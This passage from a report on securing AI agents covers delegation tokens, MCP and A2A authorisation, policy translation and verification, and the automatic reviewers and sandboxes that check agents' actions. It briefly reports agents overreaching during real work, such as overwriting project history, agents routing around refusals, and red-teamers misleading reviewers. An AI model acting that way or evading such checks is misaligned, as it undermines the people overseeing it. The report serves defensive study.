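Developers don't get this kind of protection by default. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, together with the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They looked for protection against four threats:

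- **Confused deputy:** an injection makes an agent misuse authority it legitimately has.
- **Token theft:** an attacker copies a token and uses it elsewhere.
- **Privilege escalation:** an injection makes an agent obtain or use permissions that its task doesn't need.
- **Compromised sub-agent:** an attacker controls a sub-agent that has more authority than its part of the task requires.

By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen protected against none of these, and MCP's rules protected only against token theft, and only partially. The researchers ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's specification. None of the three frameworks is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add their own controls. Dantuluri and Sundi also cite an independent audit that found a similar gap in LangGraph.

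Their solution is a broker, a program between the agents and their tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker exchanges the first agent's token for a new one that covers only the subtask, expires soon, and works only for the second agent. An agent can therefore delegate access to one file in a folder, which AGENTCAP's conditions don't allow. The broker checks every tool call and records the chain of delegation behind it.

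In tests, the broker blocked all four threats, while a typical set-up that the researchers also built blocked none. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent with a shared bearer token could take all 8,100, while one with a token from the broker could take 1.5 on average. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds.

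These results are less impressive than they look. The 1.5 follows almost directly from the set-up, because it is the average size of the subtasks the researchers assigned. Any sound signature scheme can also easily reject random forgeries. The tests didn't use a live model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles and has not released the broker's code. They acknowledge that a stolen token still works if the thief can also impersonate the agent it belongs to. The broker also can't stop an agent from misusing an action that its subtask permits, so it solves only part of the confused deputy problem.

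### What the Model Context Protocol specifies

MCP matters more than either of these prototypes because so many developers use it. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) gives a figure of more than 400 million downloads a month for its development kits. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), use OAuth, the system behind the web pages that ask whether one app may access your account in another:

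1. The agent's software contacts a tool server without a token. The server refuses, explains where to get one, and should list the permissions, called scopes, that the request needs.
2. The user approves those scopes in a browser.
3. An authorisation server issues a token for that tool server.
4. The software sends the token with every request, and the tool server checks that the token is meant for it.

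A tool server must reject tokens meant for other servers. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) prohibits the server from forwarding the agent's token to another service, so it has to get a separate token for that service. Otherwise, the service might wrongly assume that the tool server had checked the forwarded token, and the service's logs could attribute the request to the wrong program.

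Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes another confused deputy. Suppose a tool server connects many apps to an outside calendar service and uses the same identity for all of them. Maya approves the connection once, and the calendar service saves a cookie in her browser so it won't have to ask again. An attacker registers an app with the tool server and sends Maya a link. When she clicks it, the calendar service finds the cookie and skips the approval page, so the attacker's app gets access to her calendar. The tool server must ask Maya to approve each app separately before it contacts the calendar service.

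MCP's approach to scopes only partly follows least privilege. An agent should start with few scopes and request more as it needs them. But each time it requests a new one, its software should also request all the scopes it had before, so it keeps the permissions it needs for other work. An agent that reads files in the morning and edits one at noon may therefore have both permissions all afternoon. If the server doesn't list the scopes that a request needs, the software requests every scope the server advertises.

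Authorisation is also optional in MCP, and these rules don't cover tool servers that run on the user's own machine and communicate directly with the agent's software. The rules don't require an agent to narrow its permissions when it delegates to another agent, either. Many developers omit even the protections that MCP offers. Dantuluri and Sundi cite a survey of 7,973 live tool servers, over 40% of which exposed tools without authentication. The survey's researchers tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each.

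### What Agent2Agent specifies

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, reached version 1.0 in March 2026. It requires encrypted connections in production, and agents must authenticate every incoming request. Agents may sign their agent cards, the descriptions that other agents use to find them. A signature shows who published a card and that nobody has altered it, but the card may still contain prompt injections.

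Version 1.0 also lets an agent pause a task to ask for permission. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from an open project that builds identity software for agents, gives an example. An engineer asks an agent to find out why an online checkout is slow and fix it if that is safe. The agent delegates this to a specialist agent, which finds it needs to restart the payment service. The specialist pauses its task and asks the first agent for authorisation. The first agent then pauses its own task and asks the engineer.

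A2A does not define how much the engineer's approval covers, how long it lasts or how anyone can revoke it. Under the current draft, agents should not assume that an approval also covers later messages about the same task. Developers have to settle these points themselves or with others, so two agents that both follow A2A may still interpret the same approval differently.

Under the A2A specification, the resulting credential should normally go directly to the specialist, because every agent that relays a credential can read it. If agents do relay it, the specification recommends encrypting it and making it usable only by the agent that requested it.

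Checks between agents are also difficult because an A2A message has no field for the operation it requests, so the receiving agent has to infer the operation from ordinary text. A monitor can apply a rule to a tool call named `restart_service`, but it has no such name to check in "please get the payments working again". AGNTCY proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation and the resources involved. The declaration could only reduce what the sender may request, because otherwise an agent could gain authority by claiming it. The extension does not exist yet, and AGNTCY has an interest in promoting it because it would work with AGNTCY's own permission system.

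### Taking permission back

A company that discovers a compromised agent needs to cancel the agent's authority and any authority the agent has delegated. AGENTCAP does this by checking for revocation at every step of the chain. If Maya's company revokes the assistant's token at 10:04, the reading agent's next call fails, even though its own token doesn't expire until 10:05.

Revocation requires the gateway to have an up-to-date list of revoked tokens. The gateway can check a token's signature without contacting the issuer, but the signature doesn't show whether the issuer has since revoked the token. Kasselman and colleagues therefore treat short-lived credentials as an alternative to revocation. A thief can use a 30-second token for at most 30 seconds, even if no revocation notice arrives. However, a long task needs many renewals, and the issuer must keep refusing new tokens to a compromised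 agent.

Companies also have less reason to hesitate before revoking a narrow token. According to MCP's guidance, revoking a token with broad permissions disrupts everything the agent is doing. Revoking a token that only allows the agent to read one folder stops only the work that needs that folder.

### Agents run by different organisations

All this is harder when the agents belong to different companies. AGENTCAP relies on a single trusted policy engine, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between independently run agents to future work. If Maya's assistant delegates a task to an agent at the auditor's firm, the two companies have to agree on whose tokens to accept and how to share revocations.

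Even establishing identity can take a lot of work. Usually, someone registers each agent with each partner and exchanges a secret, so a company with 20 agents and ten partners would need 200 registrations. MCP now recommends that an agent's software use a web address as its identifier instead. The partner looks up the address to find the software's details and public keys, so no one has to register it beforehand. This shows who controls the address, but the partner still has to decide whether to trust them.

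AAP, an IETF (2026) draft, proposes a common format for delegation between organisations and a time limit within which revocations must spread. Until companies adopt something like it, a company can keep control by accepting outside requests only through a few narrow tools and checking each request against its own policy. For example, the auditor's agent could request a named invoice without holding a token for the company's file server.

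### A valid token for the wrong job

A token shows that an agent is allowed to take an action, but the user may still not want it. Suppose Maya's assistant has a valid token to pay one invoice from an approved supplier. If the supplier has inflated the bill, or the assistant picks an invoice that Maya meant to dispute, the payment still passes every check. The agents that together revealed Raj's salary could all have had valid tokens too.

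AGENTCAP has the model declare a purpose for each call, such as `pay_bill`, and the policy lists the purposes it accepts. This prevents an agent from getting a token for one purpose and using it for another. But the model writes the declaration itself, so a model that has followed an injected instruction can still declare `pay_bill`.

Users usually state their purpose in ordinary language, and AGNTCY notes that nothing further down the chain can check a call against that purpose. In its checkout example, software can confirm that the engineer approved a restart of the payment service, but the engineer has to judge whether a restart is the safe fix they asked for. To do so, the engineer needs to see the original request and the proposed action together before approving it.

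## Who writes the rules, and how can they be shown to be right?

A monitor enforces the rule it is given, which may be the wrong rule. If the online shop's refund rule left out the words "minus anything already refunded", the monitor would still apply it correctly to every call, but Lena could collect $60 for her kettle every time she asked. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes a rule-based checker for agents' tools, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". Palumbo and colleagues likewise limit FORGE's guarantee to the policy as written. If the policy's author left out a condition, nothing can recover it at run time.

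### Why agents' rules are harder to write than phone apps' rules

On an Android phone, the operating system's makers define a list of permissions, an app's developer picks the ones the app needs, and the user approves them. This works because an app does a fixed set of things and its developer knows what they are. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an agent has no developer who knows in advance what it will do. The user describes each task in their own words, and the agent's permissions have to follow from that description.

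The task may also change midway. After her assistant sends Tom the March budget, Maya might ask it to chase any suppliers who haven't confirmed their prices. Permissions for the first job don't cover the second, and permissions broad enough for anything she might add would protect very little. Nobody can list all the possible actions in advance, because an agent can combine tools in new ways and open any web address.

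Rules written in ordinary words are also hard to enforce. A monitor can't apply "Do not share sensitive data" until someone has defined "sensitive". The salary notes at the back of Maya's budget are sensitive in an email to Tom but routine in one to the head of payroll. Formal policy languages can't express meanings that depend on context like this, so someone has to supply those meanings through labels, lists or a model's judgement.

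### Administrators, models and existing documents

An administrator can write fixed rules for a whole company. People can read and test these rules before any agent starts work, but the rules often fit individual tasks badly. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tried two fixed policies on 20 tasks involving files and email. An agent using Gemini 1.5 Pro completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.2 under a policy that banned only deletion, and none under a policy that banned every change. However, the looser policy also allowed actions inappropriate for the task.

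Good fixed rules can also take years to write. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took around five years. Their own policy for Tether has 24 rules, plus many lists and exemptions.

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, has a language model write a new policy for each task. In their example, Alice asks the agent to answer urgent work emails. The resulting policy lets the agent send email only from Alice, to work addresses, and with "urgent" in the subject line, and it forbids deleting email. The model gives a reason in plain English for each rule, and ordinary code enforces the rules.

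The model that writes the policy receives only information the developer trusts, such as the request, file names and known email addresses, so the text of an incoming email can't influence the policy. With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks. The researchers also planted an email containing a request to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except the one where the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

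The example policy shows how a generated rule can miss its purpose. A reply to an urgent email headed "Server down" would normally have the subject "Re: Server down", so the policy would block it. The pattern for work addresses, as printed, also doesn't require the address to end after `work.com`, so it would accept `bob@work.com.example.net`. According to the English explanation, recipients must be work users, so someone who read only that would miss the error. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the explanations match the rules.

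A more careful model would make fewer of these mistakes, but it could still misjudge what the user wants. Like CaMeL's planner, it also can't take account of instructions in an email, even when the user wants the agent to follow them. Progent's policy updates are one way to handle this, and they need approval if they expand the agent's permissions.

*ActGov* (2026) describes a system in which a model drafts and revises policies before deployment. The model uses records of harmless tasks to find rules that are too strict, and records of successful attacks to find missing conditions. A solver must confirm that the policies preserve a set of safety requirements before the system uses them. *Environment Steering* (2026) also used a model to write policies for each task, but the first ten sets were corrected by hand, and some of them served as examples for the rest. The paper acknowledges that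 the policies may still be too strict or too permissive.

Companies can also translate the policies they already have. Palumbo and colleagues did this with the customer-service rules in τ²-Bench, which are hundreds of lines long for each business. The company has usually approved such policies, but they are written for people, who can fill in gaps and ask what a sentence means.

### One sentence, two rules

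Suppose the payment policy at Maya's company includes this sentence:

> Agents may make payments only in business hours and only for approved invoices, unless the request comes from the office network.

The word "unless" could lift only the need for approval, or it could lift both restrictions. A translator could therefore write either of these rules:

```
Rule A: allow if in_hours and (approved or on_network)
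Rule B: allow if (in_hours and approved) or on_network
```

At 9 p.m., an agent on the office network requests a payment. Rule A blocks it because the office is closed, but Rule B allows it. Both rules give the same result for every payment requested during business hours, so tests run in those hours would never reveal the difference.

The sentence adapts an example by Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026) in *RAISE*. In their version, only Rule A is correct, but they warn that a translator can easily produce Rule B by writing the network exception as a separate permission. The software for the policy language would accept either rule, because both are properly formed.

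### What would make a translation correct?

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes a criterion called mutual entailment. The text *N* and the formal policy *P* must agree about every action *a* in every state *s* that the system can reach:

*P* allows *a* in *s* if and only if *N* authorises *a* in *s*.

A policy can fail this test by allowing something the text forbids or by refusing something the text allows. If the text were also a formal policy, a solver could compare the two exactly, just as it could find that Rules A and B differ on the 9 p.m. payment. But the payment sentence gives no single answer to compare with either rule. Software has to interpret the sentence before deciding what it authorises, and may interpret it wrongly. The criterion therefore can't be checked directly, and it leaves three open problems.

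**Grounding** means connecting the words in the text to facts in the system. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a musician who lets band members download her new album. If the system records only that each user has the role "band member", members of any band can download the album. To restrict it to members of her band, the system must also record who belongs to which band. Later checks can't detect the wrong choice, because they all use the same vocabulary.

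**Checkability** concerns whether restricting the text or the policy language could make the comparison reliable enough to be useful. For instance, if a form had a separate exception box for each condition, the author of the payment policy would have to decide which conditions "unless" applies to.

**Synthesis** means producing the policy. Ideally, a translator would come with a limit on how far its policy can differ from the text, and could update the policy as the task changes.

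AutoCedar tackles parts of all three. A model proposes a vocabulary and a small formal condition for each requirement, and a reviewer approves or rejects each of them. The system also asks the reviewer whether a list of permitted cases is complete if the document doesn't say. It then calculates a floor *L*, the set of requests the policy must allow, and a ceiling *U*, the set it may allow. A model writes the final policy, and a solver checks that

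*L* ⊆ *P* ⊆ *U*,

where *P* now stands for the set of requests the policy allows. The floor prevents the policy from refusing too much, and the ceiling prevents it from allowing too much. If a reviewer later finds a mistake, only the conditions it affects need fresh approval. But the solver compares the policy with the approved conditions rather than with the original text, so an error in those conditions carries over into the policy.

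### Checking a translation in FORGE

FORGE can use a language model to translate written rules into Datalog. The model may leave out a clause, misstate a condition or invent a rule, so Palumbo and colleagues check whether every relevant requirement in the text has at least one formal rule (coverage) and whether the text supports every formal rule (faithfulness).

The rule against leaks passes the tests for both coverage and faithfulness because it has one condition for each part of the written requirement. Coverage would fail if the model had left the rule out, and faithfulness would fail if the model had added a ban on all attachments.

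Neither check settles how to read the payment sentence. Rule B accounts for every part of the sentence and adds nothing to it, so a checker who reads "unless" broadly would pass it. Palumbo and colleagues also recommend analysing the finished policy for contradictions, redundant rules and conditions that would block an important action. Asking whether a payment can ever go through at night would reveal the problem with Rule B, but someone has to think of the question. If a check finds a problem, the error may be in the translation or in the original text, and the policy needs revision either way.

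Tests that check only a policy's structure catch far fewer errors. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) discusses an earlier system, Text2NGAC, which has five such tests. One checks that no rule both allows and denies the same access. When Text2NGAC's developers planted errors in correct policies, the tests caught only 9.2% of the errors.

### How accurate is automatic translation?

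Vatsa and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used models to turn formal policies into English and back. Reasoning models recovered an equivalent policy 93.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for other models. But English produced from a formal policy is probably clearer than most company documents, and newer tests have given lower scores. The tests in this table use Cedar, Amazon's policy language.

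| Study | Test | Model asked directly | With the study's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 375 requirements, with every check passed | 33.6% (GPT-6 Astra), 30.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 46.9% and 48.0% (two smaller, specially trained models) |
| Vatsa and colleagues | 200 requirements, with exactly the same requests allowed as in a reference policy | 66.0% (GPT-6-Luna) | 89.0% (GPT-6-Luna) |
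| Vatsa and colleagues | 316 access requests based on real requirements documents | 34.5% decided correctly (GPT-6-Luna) | 84.8% decided correctly (GPT-6-Luna) |

The leading models rarely write invalid Cedar policies. In Zhou and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra wrote a valid policy 97.9% of the time and Claude Opus 5 did so every time. They passed roughly 70% of the individual checks, but a policy is incorrect if it fails even one.

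Some of these failures may come from reasonable readings of ambiguous requirements. Software generated the checks, and Zhou and colleagues had people and models review only a sample of them. The specially trained models may have done better partly because they learned how that software interprets ambiguous sentences.

Specific feedback helps a model repair policies that fail checks. One of the trained models had a success rate of 42.9% before the final stage of its training. Repairs raised the rate to 64.0% when the researchers told the model which checks had failed and gave it examples, but by only two points when they told it just that it had failed.

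Training on one organisation's rules helped even more. A model's success rate on new rules for a single made-up organisation rose from 7.8% to 94.9% after training on 1,024 examples. The organisation's vocabulary and list of actions stayed fixed, which made the task much easier. A company with similarly stable systems might get good results, but it would first need about a thousand examples with verified policies.

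Accuracy also depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per policy. *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* reports faithful translations for 95.7% of 714 sentences. If errors were independent, a policy of 20 such sentences would be translated entirely correctly about 42% of the time (0.957²⁰).

A generated policy that leaves out a prohibition is more dangerous than an unusable one, because the error is easier to miss. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026), a model working directly from the text got fewer than one in six of 372 policies fully right, mostly because it produced no usable policy at all. In a small comparison of eight policies that needed prohibitions, direct translations were complete for three, while translations that broke the work into steps were complete for seven.

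### What a proof adds

Sistla and colleagues built Tether's policy language in Lean, a system that checks mathematical proofs by computer. They proved that every policy in the language has these properties:

- If one rule denies an action, adding permissive rules can't reverse the denial.
- If a policy requires another policy, such as a company-wide one, nothing in the first can bypass the second.
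- The order of the rules makes no difference.
- A denied action doesn't change any labels or the agent's privileges.

These properties make policies safer to edit. Maya's department, for example, can't accidentally undo a company-wide ban by adding a permission. But the properties hold for bad policies as well as good ones, so the researchers also proved seven properties of the policy they used in their experiments.

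One of the seven is that if an agent starts without secret data in its context, no sequence of allowed actions can bring any in. A proof covers every such sequence, which testing cannot do. Tether's labels, from lowest to highest, are "public", "internal", "sensitive" and "secret", and the context's label starts below "secret". Only reading a file or a network reply can raise it, and the policy blocks the agent from reading anything labelled "secret". Combining two labels below "secret" always gives another label below "secret", so the context's label stays below "secret" however many allowed actions the agent takes.

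A language model writes these proofs, but Lean checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. If a property doesn't hold, the model can look for a sequence of actions that breaks it, which helps the author find the faulty rule.

However, a policy that refused every action would also have all seven properties. The proof treats a file as secret only if it is labelled "secret", so if nobody has labelled the payroll file, the agent can read it and the theorem remains true. The proof also covers only Tether's 11 abstract actions, not its translation of real commands into those actions. The researchers relied on testing to check the translation, including randomly generated series of file operations.

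AutoCedar's results give some idea of how often a policy can meet its formal requirements and still be wrong. In the 200-case test, the solver confirmed that all 197 completed policies satisfied their floors and ceilings, but 19, almost 10%, did not match the reference policy. In all 19, the floor or ceiling was wrong. In 16, the only fault was that the floor required the policy to allow something the reference policy denied, so most errors gave people too much access. The test requirements were more explicit than real documents usually are, and Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated the system with people approving the conditions.

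People may find concrete cases easier to judge than formal conditions. The finance director at Maya's company may not be able to read either payment rule, but can say whether an agent in the office should be allowed to pay an invoice at 9 p.m. If two translations disagree, a solver can automatically find a case where they give different answers. It can't find one if both translators misread the sentence in the same way.

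The company can also limit the damage from a wrong translation. Administrators could use fixed policies like Progent's generic ones to forbid the most damaging actions, such as large payments to unknown accounts, and prove that these policies have the properties they want. A mistake in the rules a model writes for each task might still block legitimate work or allow a smaller unwanted payment.

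## What does it take to run the checks across thousands of agents?

Suppose Maya's company now runs 1,000 agents, each making 200 tool calls an hour. If its checks wrongly block 1% of those calls, the agents run into

1,000 × 200 × 0.01 = 2,000

false refusals every hour. The figures are made up for illustration. If each refusal went to a person who spent a minute on it, the company would need 34 people doing nothing else.

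Real error rates can be lower. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews a coding agent's actions in place of the user. In a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic staff, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, Maya's company would see 800 false refusals an hour. The share of tasks affected would be higher than 0.4%, because each task can involve many calls. If the errors were independent, about 10% of tasks with 25 calls would meet at least one false refusal (1 − 0.996²⁵).

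An agent can often recover from a refusal by trying something else. But Claude Code stops and asks a person after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and it ends the process if nobody is available. At a hypothetical false-refusal rate of 1%, an unattended agent making 200 calls an hour would reach the 20-refusal limit in about ten hours.

### What grows with the number of agents

The 1,000 agents need about 56 decisions a second. If they run all day, they produce 4.8 million records, or 24 gigabytes at five kilobytes each. Storing the records is easy, but using them in each decision is harder. An agent that works for eight hours makes 1,600 calls, and if every check received the agent's whole history, the harness would send nearly 1.3 million records for that one agent. It makes more sense to keep a running summary of facts such as how much the agent has spent and the most sensitive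 label it has picked up.

The Agent Control Specification is an open format from Microsoft for describing when and how to check an agent. It defines eight points for checks, including before and after each model call and each tool call. At each point, the software running the agent supplies a snapshot of the information the policy needs, and the check returns "allow", "warn", "deny" or "escalate". Because the check stores nothing between calls, any copy of it can handle any call, and a company can add copies as it adds agents. The software that supplies the snapshot must therefore keep any history the policy needs. In Microsoft's example, an agent may post to Slack until it has read a confidential document. If the snapshot doesn't record that the agent has read the document, the policy will still allow the post.

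Different teams use different software to build agents, and a company that rewrites a rule for each program may end up with slightly different versions of it. Microsoft's format puts the policy in one file that works with several programming languages, and in its tests, two implementations of the software return identical verdicts.

A new rule may also leave existing agents unchanged. In Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, administrators can set policies on how teams configure their agents, such as which models they may use. According to Microsoft, a policy that supports the "Deny" setting stops anyone from creating or updating an agent in breach of the rule, but agents that already break it are flagged and stay in place until someone fixes them.

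The milder "Audit" setting records violations without blocking them. *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress* (Imam, 2026) describes a similar option for rules on which outside addresses an agent may contact. A developer first observes the agent's connections in Audit mode, then switches to enforcement. This helps the developer find bad rules before they interrupt work. In one day, Audit mode would show Maya's company 48,000 wrongly flagged calls, but it would also let any harmful calls through.

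### How fast are the checks?

Checking fixed rules takes little computing. In Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark*, its Agent Governance Toolkit evaluated a policy, checked the agent's trust and privilege levels, and wrote a tamper-evident log entry in a median of 0.069 milliseconds. One check in 100 took longer than 0.416 milliseconds. Writing the log took most of the time. The toolkit handled 11,227 actions a second, about 200 times what the 1,000 agents need.

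A copy of an earlier benchmark file from Microsoft (2026) lists a rate of 47,085 checks a second for 1,000 concurrent agents on a single workstation. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the tests covered different amounts of work.

These are the developer's measurements of its own software, and they leave out much of what happens in a large system. Microsoft acknowledges that its published figure of under 0.1 milliseconds covers only rule evaluation. Verifying the signature on a message between agents typically adds 1 to 3 milliseconds, a network round trip adds 1 to 10, and the first contact between two agents adds 10 to 50. But a model call typically takes 200 to 2,000 milliseconds, so users would rarely notice the checks.

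Model-based reviewers cost more because they use tokens for every action they read. Anthropic limits this cost in Claude Code by allowing file reads and edits within the project without review and checking other actions in two stages. The first stage quickly allows or flags each action, and the second reasons at length about only the flagged ones. The first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of the harmless calls in Anthropic's sample. At that rate, Maya's company would send 17,000 harmless calls an hour to the second stage, which would clear all but 800.

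The published tests provide little evidence about large systems of working agents. Palumbo and colleagues ran FORGE with 32 agents at once, and its median decision time was still under a millisecond. Microsoft's test with 1,000 agents measured the checking software, without a live model behind each agent. Neither test shows how quickly a monitor can combine the histories of thousands of agents that keep exchanging messages, or how many approval requests those agents would generate.

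### One central checker or many local ones

A company can route every tool call through a central gateway or run a separate check beside each agent.

| | Central gateway | Check beside each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Adds a network round trip | Almost none |
| Consistency | One set of rules and one running total | Copies of the rules may be out of date, and each check keeps its own total |
| If the checker fails | Affects every agent that uses it | Affects one agent |

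Consistency matters when agents share a limit. Suppose the agents together may spend $5,000 a day and have already spent $4,000. Two local checks, each working from that total, could each approve a $1,000 payment at the same moment and bring the total to $6,000. A central check that handles one payment at a time would refuse the second.

A central gateway is also a single point of failure. If it were down for ten minutes, the 1,000 agents would attempt about 33,000 calls. A system that fails closed would refuse them all, while one that fails open would let them all through unchecked. Microsoft's specification requires failing closed, which is safer for payments but might be wrong for an agent that watches for fires. A mixed system could use local checks for rules that depend only on the call and a central check for shared totals.

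When an operator withdraws a permission, the change takes time to reach every place that enforces it. In *Five Questions, Five Drills*, Wiggers (2026) removed one insurance-claims agent's access to its files in Microsoft's cloud during a run, then tried a read every ten seconds. Six more reads succeeded before the storage service began refusing them, 60 seconds after the change. According to Microsoft's documentation, a change can take up to ten minutes to take effect. An agent making 200 calls an hour could make about 33 calls in that time, and 1,000 such agents sharing the withdrawn permission could make about 33,000.

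Wiggers therefore put a kill switch in the gateway that handles the agent's model calls. The gateway checks the agent's identity against a list of disabled agents before passing each request to the model. It also limits how many tokens each agent can use per minute and each task can use per hour. Refusing the next model call prevents the agent from choosing another action, but it can't stop a tool call that is already running.

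### What happens when people have to approve

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. They rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object to some kinds of request, though some of those rejections presumably reflected disagreement about how to do the work rather than concern about danger.

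Anthropic paid for a more direct test with 1,053 professional testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and partway through, a research company replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Adding human review to the automatic reviewer would have helped very little, because the testers caught only six commands that it missed.

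The testers weren't risking their own code, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to be explained by the testers' lower stakes alone, and the decline over a session is what one would expect from approval fatigue.

Too many approval requests also lead users to remove the check. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which can do almost anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similar rules among OpenAI's staff. One let Codex start an unrestricted copy of itself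 without asking.

Developers have reduced the number of requests in two ways. The first is the sandbox. In Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, published in October 2025, the company reports that letting Claude Code act freely within set folders and approved network addresses cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. The second is an automatic reviewer for the actions that remain. Trębacz and colleagues give a snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI:

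| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to the automatic reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found another way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped and asked the user | 3 |

Without the reviewer, all 720 would have interrupted someone. If Maya's agents behaved the same way, people would face 14,400 requests an hour without the reviewer and 60 with it. At a minute each, those requests would take 240 full-time approvers without the reviewer and one with it. OpenAI cautions that the ratios depend on the work and on how the company sets up its sandbox.

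The snapshot shows how rarely people get interrupted. It doesn't measure how often the reviewer is wrong, so OpenAI tested that with artificial cases. The reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent had overreached and 99.3% of those caused by certain kinds of prompt injection. Red-teamers still found ways to mislead it. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer evaluates an action only when an agent asks to cross a boundary, so it misses harm done inside the sandbox.

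Anthropic's reviewer did worse on real cases, missing 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone too far during employees' work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to overwrite the project's history. Some of the 52 actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch some of these errors. Anthropic accepts that its reviewer may be worse than a person who carefully checks every action, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

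Sessions from ordinary use showed a similar pattern to the experiment. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged between May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic reviewer. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work, and because a model graded the harm.

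When one agent delegates to another, the reviewer needs extra checks. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction in place of the user's message, so everything the instruction asks for looks authorised. Claude Code therefore reviews the task before handing it over, while it can still compare the task with what the user said. When the results come back, it reviews the second agent's actions in case an injection misled that agent. If it finds a problem, it passes the results on with a warning. Every delegation adds two reviews, and frequent warnings could add to the multi-agent security tax, the loss of cooperation among wary agents.

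### What companies can deploy now

Amazon's policy controls use a central gateway to check each request against a customer's rules before an agent can use a tool. In March, AWS announced that customers could write these rules in Cedar, or in ordinary English for software to translate into Cedar (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Security staff can change the rules without touching the agent's code. AWS promises "deterministic enforcement" for every action through the gateway (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*), but this doesn't cover actions that take another route. In June, AWS added screening for harmful content and sensitive information to these policies (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). Amazon charges by use for policy evaluations, so the bill grows with the number of calls.

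Microsoft offers both local and managed checks. In April 2026 it released the Agent Governance Toolkit, open-source software that developers can run in the same process as an agent. Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?* (2026) describes a managed service for companies that host their agents on Microsoft Foundry, its platform for building agents. The service applies a company's rules while the agents run. Developers attach a set of controls to an agent, and Foundry enforces them without further code. A separate dashboard lists agents that use a forbidden model or lack a required protection, even if those agents are doing their jobs well.

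The November announcement says that built-in filters for harmful content and prompt attacks are available, while the system is still "evolving to support" a company's own business rules and judgements by a language model. In one example, an insurer's AI agent must verify a customer's identity before changing who will receive a payout, and a model looks for signs that someone is pressuring the customer. Microsoft calls such policies illustrative and says their availability depends on which controls and checkpoints Foundry supports.

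One of the preview features turns a written safety policy into lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, then scores an agent separately on whether it did something forbidden and whether it refused something legitimate. According to its Foundry documentation, Microsoft provides preview features without a service guarantee and doesn't recommend them for live systems.

Microsoft (2026) reports that since May, organisations have registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, its system for keeping track of them. Registration gives an agent an entry in an inventory and often an identity that administrators can revoke, but it doesn't mean that a monitor checks the agent's actions. The figure is therefore better evidence of demand for such controls than of how well they work.

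Anthropic has also released its sandbox as open-source software. It restricts both file access and network connections, because an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the files it can read, and one with unrestricted file access could weaken the sandbox itself. Two limits matter to a company that installs it widely. First, the sandbox built into Claude Code covers shell commands, but Anthropic notes that the agent's own file tools, tool servers and hooks still run directly on the user's machine. Second, data can still leave through any permitted network connection. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its own designs partly because of failures along permitted connections.

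### Which guidance is binding?

Most official and industry guidance on agent security is voluntary. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, has a list of ten risks for AI agents, including hijacked goals, misused tools and failures that spread from one agent to another. Companies can ignore the list, though customers and auditors may ask whether they follow it. Microsoft (2026) says its toolkit is the first to address all ten risks with fast, deterministic rules. This is a vendor's claim about what its product covers, not a measurement of how much it reduces each risk. Faster rules also won't stop people from trusting agents too readily, which is one of the ten risks.

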